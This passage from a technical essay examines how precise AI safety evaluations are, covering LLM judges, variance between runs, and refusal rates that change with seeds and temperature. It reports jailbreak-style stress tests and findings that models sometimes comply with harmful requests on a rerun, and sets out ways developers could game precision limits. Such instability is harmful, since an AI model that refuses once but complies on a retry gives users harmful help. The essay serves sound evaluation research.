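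A single statistic wasn't enough. In three experiments with identical designs, people rated the fluency of scientific definitions written by three systems. The CV* for the systems ranged from 20% to 31%, so all three would exceed a 15% limit, but their order was the same in every experiment. In another pair of experiments, on computer-written news headlines, the ratings of overall quality had an average CV* of 45% and the order of the three systems reversed completely.

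The argument for an RSD limit is stronger for release thresholds than for leaderboards, so whether the fluency experiments should fail depends on how their results are used. A customer choosing between models needs the right order and can tolerate raters who are more generous one month than the next. But a developer that has promised to withhold any model with an attack success rate above 7% needs the rate itself to be stable.

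*QRA++* treats reproducibility as a matter of degree, not as success or failure. Its rough guides are that a CV* below about 12% is good for evaluations by people, and one below 1% is good for scores that a program computes. Like Horwitz's curve, these figures come from observing past results. They apply when evaluators reassess exactly the same outputs under the same conditions, which for a safety test would mean judging saved responses again. Neither figure applies to a rerun with new seeds, which produces new responses and should vary more. The gap between 12% and 1% also makes a single limit hard to justify. A 10% limit would reject some human evaluations that Belz regards as good, and accept automatic scores that vary by up to ten times the 1% guide.

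### A limit of 0.1 for AI judges

Choi and colleagues do set a pass mark. They tested whether seven language models behave like stable measuring instruments when rating texts or images. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. They rated summaries, chat replies, assistant responses and generated images on a total of 20 criteria, such as fluency and helpfulness. All seven are older models, so newer ones may do better.

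Each judge received four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typing errors in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. The temperature was zero throughout.

The researchers analysed the ratings with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a hidden quantity, such as a pupil's ability, from a set of answers. Here the hidden quantity is the quality $\theta_j$ of text or image $j$. Under version $p$ of the instructions, the probability that the judge gives at least rating $k$ is

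$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k \mid \theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

where $\alpha_p$ describes how sharply the ratings respond to quality and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the probability reaches one half. The values of α and β can differ between the four versions, but each text has only one θ.

Choi and colleagues calculate the CV by first grouping the texts by the rating they received under one version of the instructions. They calculate the variance of θ within each group and average the results, which shows how similar in quality the texts with the same rating are. They repeat this for all four versions, and the CV is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. A judge passes if its CV is below 0.1, or 10%.

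A second test measures reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from real differences between texts rather than from uncertainty in the estimates. The pass mark is 0.7, a convention from psychology.

No judge met both limits on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on 6 of the 20 criteria, and the smaller Qwen3 model met them on none. For text, the CVs were mostly below 0.3, and larger models' scores tended to vary less. On the fluency of summaries, for example, GPT-4o had a CV of 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini had one of 0.60. For images, the CVs ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

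Failing the test could lead to more repeatable ratings. When the researchers gave GPT-4o more detailed instructions for rating the naturalness of chat replies, its CV fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason step by step lowered the CV to 0.01. But these changes didn't always help. One Llama 4 model's CV for coherence fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with the detailed instructions, then rose to 0.53 with step-by-step reasoning.

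### What the judge limit measures

Although the 0.1 limit resembles one a chemist would use, Choi and colleagues calculate the CV from variances, whereas a chemist would calculate it from the results themselves. A CV calculated from variances can miss a large change in the results. Suppose a judge rates how harmful responses are from 1 to 5, and replacing a word in its instructions with a synonym makes it add one point to every rating. If no response originally had a 5, the same responses still share a rating, so the variance within each group is unchanged and the CV across the two versions is exactly zero. Yet if the evaluator counts ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful, every response previously rated 3 now counts as a failure, and the attack success rate could double.

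Using variances made sense because the scale for θ is centred near zero, and a CV is useless when the mean is close to zero. A variance has a true zero, so dividing by the mean variance is meaningful. But the resulting statistic measures whether the ratings distinguish texts equally finely under each version of the instructions, and a safety evaluator also needs to know whether the ratings stay the same.

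For images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a CV of at least 1.0 on all six criteria, ten times the limit, while its reliability was between 0.92 and 0.94. Choi and colleagues conclude that such judges are sensitive to the exact wording of their instructions but order images reliably once the wording is fixed. An evaluator who always uses the same instructions might reasonably keep one. However, part of the high reliability may come from the 11-point image scale, since moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised every judge's reliability to at least 0.90 on three of the chat criteria.

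A judge can also have a low CV but poor reliability. When the smaller Qwen3 model rated whether chat replies were understandable, its CV was only 0.03, but its reliability was 0.53, so nearly half the variation in its quality estimates was uncertainty. It would have easily passed a limit on CV alone. A CV limit should therefore be paired with a test of whether the judge can tell good responses from bad ones.

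### Where the 10% comes from

Choi and colleagues justify the 10% limit in a footnote. They first cite Chebyshev's inequality, by which at least three-quarters of any distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean. With a CV of 10%, two standard deviations are 20% of the mean. That is correct, but the theorem applies equally well to any other limit. A CV of 15% puts at least three-quarters of the results within 30% of the mean, and the theorem can't be used to decide whether 20% or 30% is close enough.

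The CV also comes from four values. If the four versions were a random sample of possible wordings and the values followed a normal distribution, an observed CV of 0.10 would have a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.29. A judge's observed CV would have to be 0.034 or less to keep the bound within the 0.10 limit.

The footnote also justifies the limit by convention. It cites *Use of Coefficient of Variation in Assessing Variability of Quantitative Assays* (Reed, Lynn and Meade, 2002), a paper in a clinical immunology journal, as evidence that analytical chemists widely treat a CV below 0.1 as a sign of high precision. Laboratory medicine does have such a convention. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review, gives 10% as the acceptable limit when a laboratory measures the same sample in duplicate within one assay, and 15% for comparisons between runs. But the 10% limit applies to repeatability,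 whereas changing the wording of a judge's instructions is closer to a robustness test.

The main use of Reed, Lynn and Meade's work is a formula that explains what a given CV means in practice. Candia, Daya and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of variability in the plasma 7k SomaScan proteomics assay*, used it to estimate CVs for 7,288 proteins from duplicate blood samples. If repeated measurements follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, the probability that two of them differ by a factor of $F$ or more is

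$$p(F)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\ln F}{\sqrt{2\ln(1+\text{CV}^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the CV is a fraction, so that 10% is 0.1. The formula gives these probabilities:

| CV | Two results differ by a factor of 1.2 or more | By a factor of 1.5 or more | By a factor of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
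| 20% | 52% | 15% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 66% | 33% | 9.5% |

A 10% limit has no special significance. The formula calculates a CV limit from the largest difference between repeats that the user will tolerate. According to *Assessment of Variability in the SOMAscan Assay*, laboratories that test blood serum widely regarded a twofold difference between repeats as the most they could accept. If up to 5% of pairs may differ that much, the CV can be as high as 25%. A laboratory that wants no more than 5% of pairs to differ by a factor of 1.2 or more needs a CV of 6.6% or lower. A 10% limit corresponds to a tolerance of about 1.3, which might suit some purposes, but Choi and colleagues do not argue for that tolerance.

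The formula is more useful for safety evaluations than the number. In the example with 200 harmful requests, the RSD was 10.9%, so about one pair of runs in seven would differ by a factor of 1.25 or more, such as 12 failures in one run and 15 in the other. Developers can judge whether that is acceptable more easily than whether an RSD of 10.9% is.

### Meeting the limit without learning anything

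The obvious objection to any precision limit is that a developer can meet it by fixing the seed, or by running at temperature zero on a deterministic server, while users of the product still get varying responses. Choi and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, so their CV includes almost no variation from sampling. Testing at temperature zero is defensible for a judge that always runs at that setting, but it would be misleading for a chatbot that doesn't.

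Belz's two-phase procedure is open to the same abuse. Researchers following it keep holding more conditions constant until the precision is "as small as desired", and a developer who holds everything constant will eventually reach zero. This is harmless in research, where the aim is to find out which condition caused the spread, but it becomes a loophole when a pass depends on the precision figure.

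Belz considered a version of the objection, that researchers could make repeated measurements identical by running everything in a container. Belz replied that repeatability testing should assess variation under normal use, and that even researchers don't always run systems in containers. Containers also can't be used for human raters. Once a field has agreed on standard conditions, Belz also drops the step of fixing further ones.

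A limit therefore needs a protocol that says what must vary as well as what must stay the same. For a refusal test, it could require a fresh seed for every run, the temperature and system instructions of the released product, a named judge and a minimum number of runs. It would also have to deal with less obvious tricks:

- A developer could report averages of four runs as single results, which is fair only if it also bases its release decisions on such averages.
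- It could report refusals instead of failures, because the same spread divided by a larger mean gives a smaller RSD.
- It could repeat the whole study until it passed. With six runs per attempt, a test with a true RSD of 20% has a 61% chance of meeting a 15% limit at least once in three attempts, up from 27% in one.
- It could classify an inconvenient change as a different test. Choi and colleagues treat a full paraphrase of the instructions as a new instrument that needs its own assessment. This is reasonable, but it means that a pass covers only small changes in wording.

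These rules would make gaming harder, but they would lose some of the simplicity that made a single percentage attractive. A refusal test, a judge, and a jailbreak test with an adaptive attacker would each need its own protocol, and an RSD of 10% under one would not mean the same as 10% under another. The essay-grading program's CV* varied with the test conditions. Averaged across its 11 versions, it was 8.7% for four experiments that shared the same test data and seed, and 14.9% for four that did not, so under a 10% limit the program would pass on the first set and fail on the second.

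## The case for separating the sources of variation first

Suppose an evaluator repeats a jailbreak test over several months and gets an RSD of 20%. The cause could be random sampling, a new version of the judge, an update to the provider's software or a different set of prompts. More runs would average out the random sampling, but they wouldn't fix an unstable judge or a set of prompts too small to represent the requests that worry the developer. The evaluator would have to freeze the judge or check it against human labels. Statisticians therefore argue that evaluators should first estimate how much variation comes from each source, called its variance component, and then report an interval based on those estimates.

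Manufacturers use "gauge repeatability and reproducibility" studies to divide the variation in their measurements among the parts, the measuring system and repeated readings. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapts this method to panels of AI judges, with separate terms for the item, the judge and changes in the judging conditions.

### What changes between repeats

The kinds of repeat that the chemists' terms describe call for different remedies.

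| What changes | Chemists' term | Remedy if the results vary too much |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | Repeatability | Average more runs |
| Day, serving software, hardware or judge version, within one organisation | Intermediate precision | Freeze the setup, or average over several setups |
| The team that runs the test | Reproducibility | Write a fuller protocol and share the code |
| Wording or temperature, on purpose | Robustness | Fix the setting, or report results across its range |
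| The prompts | None, because this is a new sample | Use more prompts |

The last row has no precision term because chemists define precision for a single homogeneous sample. Replacing 200 harmful requests with 200 others is like taking tablets from another part of the batch, where the tablets may differ. Paraphrases are borderline. Rewording a request for a phishing email tests robustness, but if the email now has to impersonate a tax office instead of a bank, the request is arguably a new prompt.

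A repeatability study can miss a difference that an intermediate precision study would find. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) put 100 simple questions about compass directions to GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%. The difference is small, but chance would not easily explain it. An evaluator who used only one of the services could not have found it by repeating the test, because every run would have had the same offset.

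### Whether temperature belongs to the method

In chemistry, an instrument's temperature is part of the method. A language model's sampling temperature is harder to classify because it also affects the responses that users receive.

Blackwell and colleagues recommend a temperature of zero and a fixed seed unless the evaluator needs creative answers or wants to test a model's default settings. Fixing the temperature and seed made most of their scores vary less, so fewer repeats were enough. But it can also change the average score, and therefore what the test measures. On a larger set of 5,760 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55% with default settings and 59% with both fixed.

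*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompt wording as a random factor and temperature as a fixed one. An evaluator could have written the instructions in many other ways, and the result should hold on average across them. Temperature, however, is a setting that somebody chooses, not a sample from a population. Messing therefore recommends reporting sensitivity to temperature alongside the score. If temperatures were combined into one RSD, a developer could also get a smaller figure by choosing to test at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0, 0.5 and 1.

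Whether temperature belongs to the method or the system probably depends on who controls it. The evaluator sets the judge's temperature, so it is part of the method. The company behind a chatbot sets the chatbot's temperature, so it is part of the system, and an evaluator who lowers it to zero is testing a different product. This matters for refusals. For one model, Larsen found that a single response agreed with the result from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Where customers can choose the temperature, the evaluator should test several values and report each result. *Instability Floors* (2026), a fairness audit of medical AI agents, had to use the default sampling of two hosted models because the agent software offered no way to change it.

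### The variance of a score

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives harmful help in response to prompt $i$. This probability varies across the population of possible prompts, because some prompts almost always get a refusal and others almost never do. Its variance across that population is the between-prompt variance, $\sigma_b^2$.

A single response either is harmful or isn't, so its variance around $p_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides this by $R$. The observed rate $\hat{p}_i$ for a randomly chosen prompt therefore varies both because prompts differ and because the model's responses to the same prompt differ, and the two variances add:

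$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_i) = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}, \qquad \mu_w = E[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the mean within-prompt variance. The score is the average of $\hat{p}_i$ over $N$ independently chosen prompts, which divides everything by $N$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second. If the evaluator cares only about the prompts in the test, the differences between them are not a source of error and the variance is just $\mu_w/(NR)$.

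Take the developer whose six runs of 200 requests produced harmful help 12, 15, 11, 14, 13 and 13 times. Suppose the model always helps with nine of the requests, helps half the time with another eight, and never helps with the remaining 183. The expected count is 9 + 4 = 13, and the standard deviation is √(8 × 0.25) = 1.41, the same as in the six runs. The within-prompt variance $\mu_w$ is 2/200 = 0.01, and the between-prompt variance is about 0.051. The formula then gives these standard errors, in percentage points, for a rate of 6.5%:

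| Design | Total responses | Standard error for the same prompts | Standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 run | 200 | 0.71 | 1.74 |
| 200 prompts, 6 runs | 1,200 | 0.29 | 1.62 |
| 200 prompts, unlimited runs | – | 0 | 1.59 |
| 400 prompts, 1 run | 400 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| 1,200 prompts, 1 run | 1,200 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The RSD of 10.9%, which met a 15% limit, is the standard deviation of 0.71 divided by the mean of 6.5. It applies only to reruns with the same prompts. If every run had used 200 new prompts, the expected standard deviation would have been 1.74, giving an RSD of 27%, and the test would have failed.

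Six runs of 200 prompts give a 95% interval of about 5.9% to 7.1% for those prompts, but 3.3% to 9.7% for the population they came from. Treating the 1,200 responses as independent gives 5.1% to 7.9%, which is too wide for the same prompts because it counts the stable differences between them as noise. It is also too narrow for new prompts, because six responses to one prompt provide much less information than responses to six different prompts.

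Separating the two components takes at least two runs. In a single run, every prompt scores 0 or 1, so the evaluator can't tell a model that always helps with the same 13 requests from one that helps with each of 26 requests half the time.

### How much repetition helps

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both components for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website that runs programmers' code against hidden tests. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompt templates, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. Intervals that treated the runs as independent were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

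Even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, which left little random variation for repetition to remove.

These results come from coding tests, and safety tests may differ. Both a higher temperature and prompts that a model refuses about half the time would usually increase the within-prompt variance. Developers who build tests from cases that earlier models handled badly may end up with many such prompts. Safety tests also need judges, whose mistakes are harder to control than those of LeetCode's automatic checks. In the example with 200 requests, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by about 9%, but that figure depends on the invented probabilities.

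The best number of runs also depends on what prompts cost. If $c_p$ is the cost of adding a prompt and $c_g$ the cost of one response, Zhou and colleagues find that the most precise design for a given budget has

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

runs per prompt. With their typical ratio of 0.28 between the two variances, five runs are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a response. If a virologist's exam question cost 1,000 times as much as a response, the formula would recommend about 17 runs. For harmful requests that a program can generate almost for free, one run of as many different requests as possible would be more precise. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs, because the evaluator needs it to estimate the components.

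### Judges and their instructions

Extending the formula to judges adds variance terms that more prompts don't reduce. If an evaluator uses one judge with one set of instructions, any general strictness in that judge affects the score on every prompt. Averaging over several judges or wordings of the instructions would reduce this part of the variance.

Messing measured the sources of variation in the judging step on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models labelled 141 responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The 50,760 labels cost about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 44% of the total variance, while the wording of the instructions and the judge's temperature each contributed less than 5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would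 cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. The full design would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 3%.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect from wording. Zhang collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and GPT-4.1's from 3.2% to 5.2%. Changing only the wording, while keeping the instructions' structure and framing the same, still moved a model's rate by up to 20 percentage points.

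The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The standard deviation of DeepSeek V3's 12 rates is 8.8 percentage points, around a mean of 26%. Its square is about 4% of the variance of a single label, a share as small as the one Messing found. Averaging over 400 requests reduces the other 96% to a standard error of about 2.2 points but does not reduce the 8.8 points. A component can therefore make up a small share of the variance of single labels and still cause most of the error in the final rate. Messing also used rewordings generated by a language model, which may have been unusually similar, and describes the estimate for wording as a lower bound.

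Most of the variation in Zhang's results came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. For a developer worried about weapons, the headline figure of 24 points therefore overstates the variation, although 4.3 points is still large beside an average rate of 5.5%. A limit on variation from the judge's wording, like the 10% that Choi and colleagues used, would need to apply to each category separately.

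Changing the judge model can matter even more in relative terms. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' results across models correlated at 0.990 for how often the models refused harmless requests, but only 0.356 for how often they complied with harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The paper attributes such gaps partly to the lack of an agreed definition of harmful compliance, a problem that more runs would not fix.

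Asking the same judge repeatedly is a poor substitute for using different judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models choose the better of two answers several times and took the majority vote. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Panels of different judges also improved less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

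### Paraphrases and hardware

The wording of the test prompts matters too. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested nine models at temperature zero on about 10,000 harmless requests, made up of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. They compared each refused request with the five most similar requests that the model had accepted, and scored how differently the model processed them. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the requests, but 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded the threshold for severe inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

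An overall refusal rate would hide that difference. However, the score combines differences in the models' internal representations of words, token probabilities and uncertainty, rather than directly counting contradictions. The filter for paraphrases was also fairly loose, so some pairs may have differed in meaning. A simpler statistic, such as the share of originals with at least one accepted and one refused version, would be easier for an evaluator to use.

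Hardware seems to affect refusals much less than wording does. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batch size affects refusals at temperature zero. In three small models, an automatic scorer's labels changed on 0.51% of the safety items. Kadadekar checked 63 of the candidate changes by hand, and only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as compliance. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one prompt in 600.

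In a broader test of 15 models, between 0% and 2.4% of labels changed, and about twice as many responses changed from compliance to refusal as the other way. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases on a single type of processor. With standard software, 22 labels changed, but none did with software that removes the effect of batch size. Batch size is one source of variation that an evaluator can identify and eliminate.

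### Official guidance

Government bodies have mostly adopted the statisticians' approach. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, which recommends explicit statistical models and shows how to divide the variance of results. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, evaluators should choose between "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy", which covers all similar questions. These are the two targets in the table of standard errors above.

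The report's preferred tool is the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this describes the probability $p_i$ of a correct answer to question $i$ as

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \theta + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The logarithm keeps the probability between 0 and 1, which is useful when scores are close to either end. The price is extra assumptions, such as the normal distribution of $b_i$, though an evaluator can check some of them against the data.

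In an example from NIST, several models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables of penguins and a logic test that asks whether arguments are valid. Their answers to each penguin question were more consistent between runs, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to another. For a more precise score, an evaluator would gain relatively more from adding questions to the penguin test and from adding runs to the logic test.

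The UK AI Security Institute has proposed related statistical models that simultaneously estimate an AI system's performance and the quality of its automated judge. Judges can favour longer answers or answers from AI models related to them, and the institute considers these biases distinct from random noise.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, published more general advice in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends running several trials per item, recording the provider and settings, and reporting standard errors or intervals with every result. It also warns that outputs can vary at temperature zero. But it excludes refusal tests and attempts to break safeguards, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether an interval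 is too wide. NIST is also preparing broader guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft in January 2026, describes the practices as voluntary.

### What a regulator could enforce

A regulator could object that a list of variance components gives it nothing to enforce. A developer could report that 44% of the variance comes from the judges, add an interval of 3.3% to 9.7%, and release the model anyway. By contrast, a laboratory has to reject a run if its control samples miss the 15% limit. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, supports separating the sources of variance but also asks for thresholds. It points out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before entering service, with stricter targets where failure would be more serious.

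The statisticians can answer that an interval can have a limit too. Blackwell and colleagues suggest repeating a test until its prediction interval, the range in which a future average should fall, is narrow enough, perhaps less than one percentage point wide. For $n$ completed runs and $n'$ future ones, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the runs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. After the six runs in the example, the 95% interval for one more run is 4.5% to 8.5%. That is easier to understand than an RSD of 10.9%. If the standard deviation stayed the same, the developer would need about 18 runs to predict the average of another 18 to within a range of one point. However, this interval covers only reruns with the same questions, so a limit on its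 width would still be a repeatability limit.

A stricter rule would compare the interval for new prompts with the release threshold. A developer that has promised to withhold any model above 7% could have to show that the whole interval lies below 7%. The developer in the example would fail because its interval reaches 9.7%. At the same 6.5% rate, it would need roughly 9,300 prompts, run once each, to pass. The regulator would not need to choose an acceptable RSD, since an imprecise test would make it harder for the developer to pass.

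Such a rule would still have to list the sources of variation that the interval must include. A developer that counted only seeds could report 5.9% to 7.1%, and would pass with a few more runs. Variation between judges is the most difficult source to include, because evaluators rarely use more than a handful of judges and the estimate depends on which ones they choose. When Messing repeated the analysis with other panels, disagreement about particular responses made up 61% of the variance for three leading closed models but 28% for three open ones. A developer could also try several combinations of judge and wording and report the most favourable. In a simulation based on the safety data, Messing found that this could improve a score by about six percentage points, almost as much as the failure rate in the example.

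## The case that variation between runs is itself a safety result

Suppose a model refuses to write a phishing email in one run and writes it in another, with only the seed changed. If the judge labels both responses correctly, the variation comes from the model rather than the test, and a user who is refused may get the email by asking again. A precision limit would still count the disagreement against the test, and the evaluator would add runs until the average stabilized.

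Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, suggest that such results point to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", meaning that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reach a similar view from engineering. Flight software and reactor protection systems have to respond the same way every time, so engineers regard variation as a defect even when average performance is good. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise calls instability "a structural property of deployed LLM systems", citing Larsen's experiment as its main evidence on refusals.

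### Twenty answers to each request

Larsen published the experiment in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026. Of the 876 harmful requests, 491 came from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, both public test sets. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five seeds. A judge model labelled the 70,080 responses REFUSE, PARTIAL or COMPLY.

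Larsen summarises the 20 labels for a prompt with the Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of responses that carry the most common label:

$$\text{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is 20. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 direct ones, so its SSI is 9/20, or 0.45. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. Larsen describes this cut-off as "somewhat arbitrary", and changing it changes how many prompts count as unstable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share is 6.2% at 0.7, 10.4% at 0.8 and 17.6% at 0.9.

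The index measures only agreement between runs, so a model that complied all 20 times would score a perfect 1. A model that refused 16 times and complied four times would score 0.8 and count as stable, although an attacker would need only about five tries to get it to comply. The flip rate, which is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once, does include this second case.

| Model | Flip rate over all 20 runs | Prompts with SSI below 0.8 | Flip rate over 5 seeds, temperature 0 | Flip rate over 5 seeds, temperature 1 |
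|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Mean | 24.9% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 19.4% |

A flip rate can only go up as the evaluator adds runs, so it means little without the number of runs. The 20-run figures also combine runs with different seeds and different temperatures, so the last two columns are more relevant to a developer who has already chosen a temperature.

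For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run's agreement with the majority of the five seeds fell steadily as the temperature rose:

| Temperature | One run agrees with the majority | Majority of three runs agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures overstate how reliable a single run is, because that run is one of the five used to determine the majority. If a model refused a request exactly half the time and complied otherwise, one run would still match the majority of its five 69% of the time. The majority is also an odd standard for safety, since a prompt that obtains harmful help in two runs out of five is labeled REFUSE. Larsen's advice to use at least three runs per prompt helps an evaluator find the usual response, but it helps much less with finding rare failures.

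Most of the prompts were stable, but most requests for copyrighted text were not. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% fell below the cut-off, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but Zhang also found most of the variation in copyright requests in an experiment with judges' instructions. Models seem to be inconsistent mainly when it is unclear whether an answer would be harmful, so an overall flip rate of 25% probably overstates their inconsistency on requests about weapons.

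### How much of the flipping comes from the judge

A label can change because the judge labels identical responses differently. Larsen tested for this with responses that were identical character for character. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 643 of the 876 prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 154. Any change of label within those sets must come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. It gave mixed labels for one of the 643 Llama prompts and nine of the 154 Qwen prompts.

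Judge noise therefore accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. It would account for about 51 if the judge were equally inconsistent on the other 722 prompts.

Small error rates matter because a single wrong label is enough to produce a flip. If a judge mislabelled one response in 100 at random, about 18% of stable prompts would show a flip in 20 runs, which is the bottom of Larsen's range. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses. That is about one error in 450 responses, which would produce flips in about 4% of prompts if the errors were spread evenly. Llama's flip rate was 27.3%, so most of its flips come from changes in what it wrote. For Qwen 2.5, the judge disagreed with itself on 3.61% of pairs. The same calculation gives a flip rate of 31%, more than the 26.3% that Larsen observed. The errors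 probably cluster in borderline responses, and it is hard to know how much of the instability comes from Qwen rather than the judge. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

A comparison of two judges gives a different kind of evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B both labelled 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, and they agreed on 89.1%. But refusals were so common that two judges assigning labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

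$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing the difference to judge noise, since the filter may also discard responses that were borderline because the model's own behavior was unstable.

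Some flips are also less serious than others, but a change from a refusal to a hedged partial answer counts the same as a change from a refusal to full instructions. If partial answers count as compliance, the mean flip rate for the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8%. If they count as refusals, it falls to 11.4%, less than half the headline rate. This last figure is the closest to the claim that a model refuses on one run and complies on the next.

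### Larger models

Larsen tested small models with plain requests, without the disguises that jailbreaks use. Larger models also vary between runs, but most of the evidence for this comes from tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and file storage.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a simulated user that tries to talk them into breaking their rules, over an average of about 15 turns. The share of test configurations in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least once rose from 3% with one run to 8% with five. For the much older GPT-4o, it rose from 23% to 42%. If every configuration had the same chance of failure and the runs were independent, five runs would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's figure to 14% and GPT-4o's to 73%. The smaller increases suggest that the agents fail repeatedly in some configurations and rarely in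 others. Part of the variation comes from the simulated user, which changes its approach in response to the agent.

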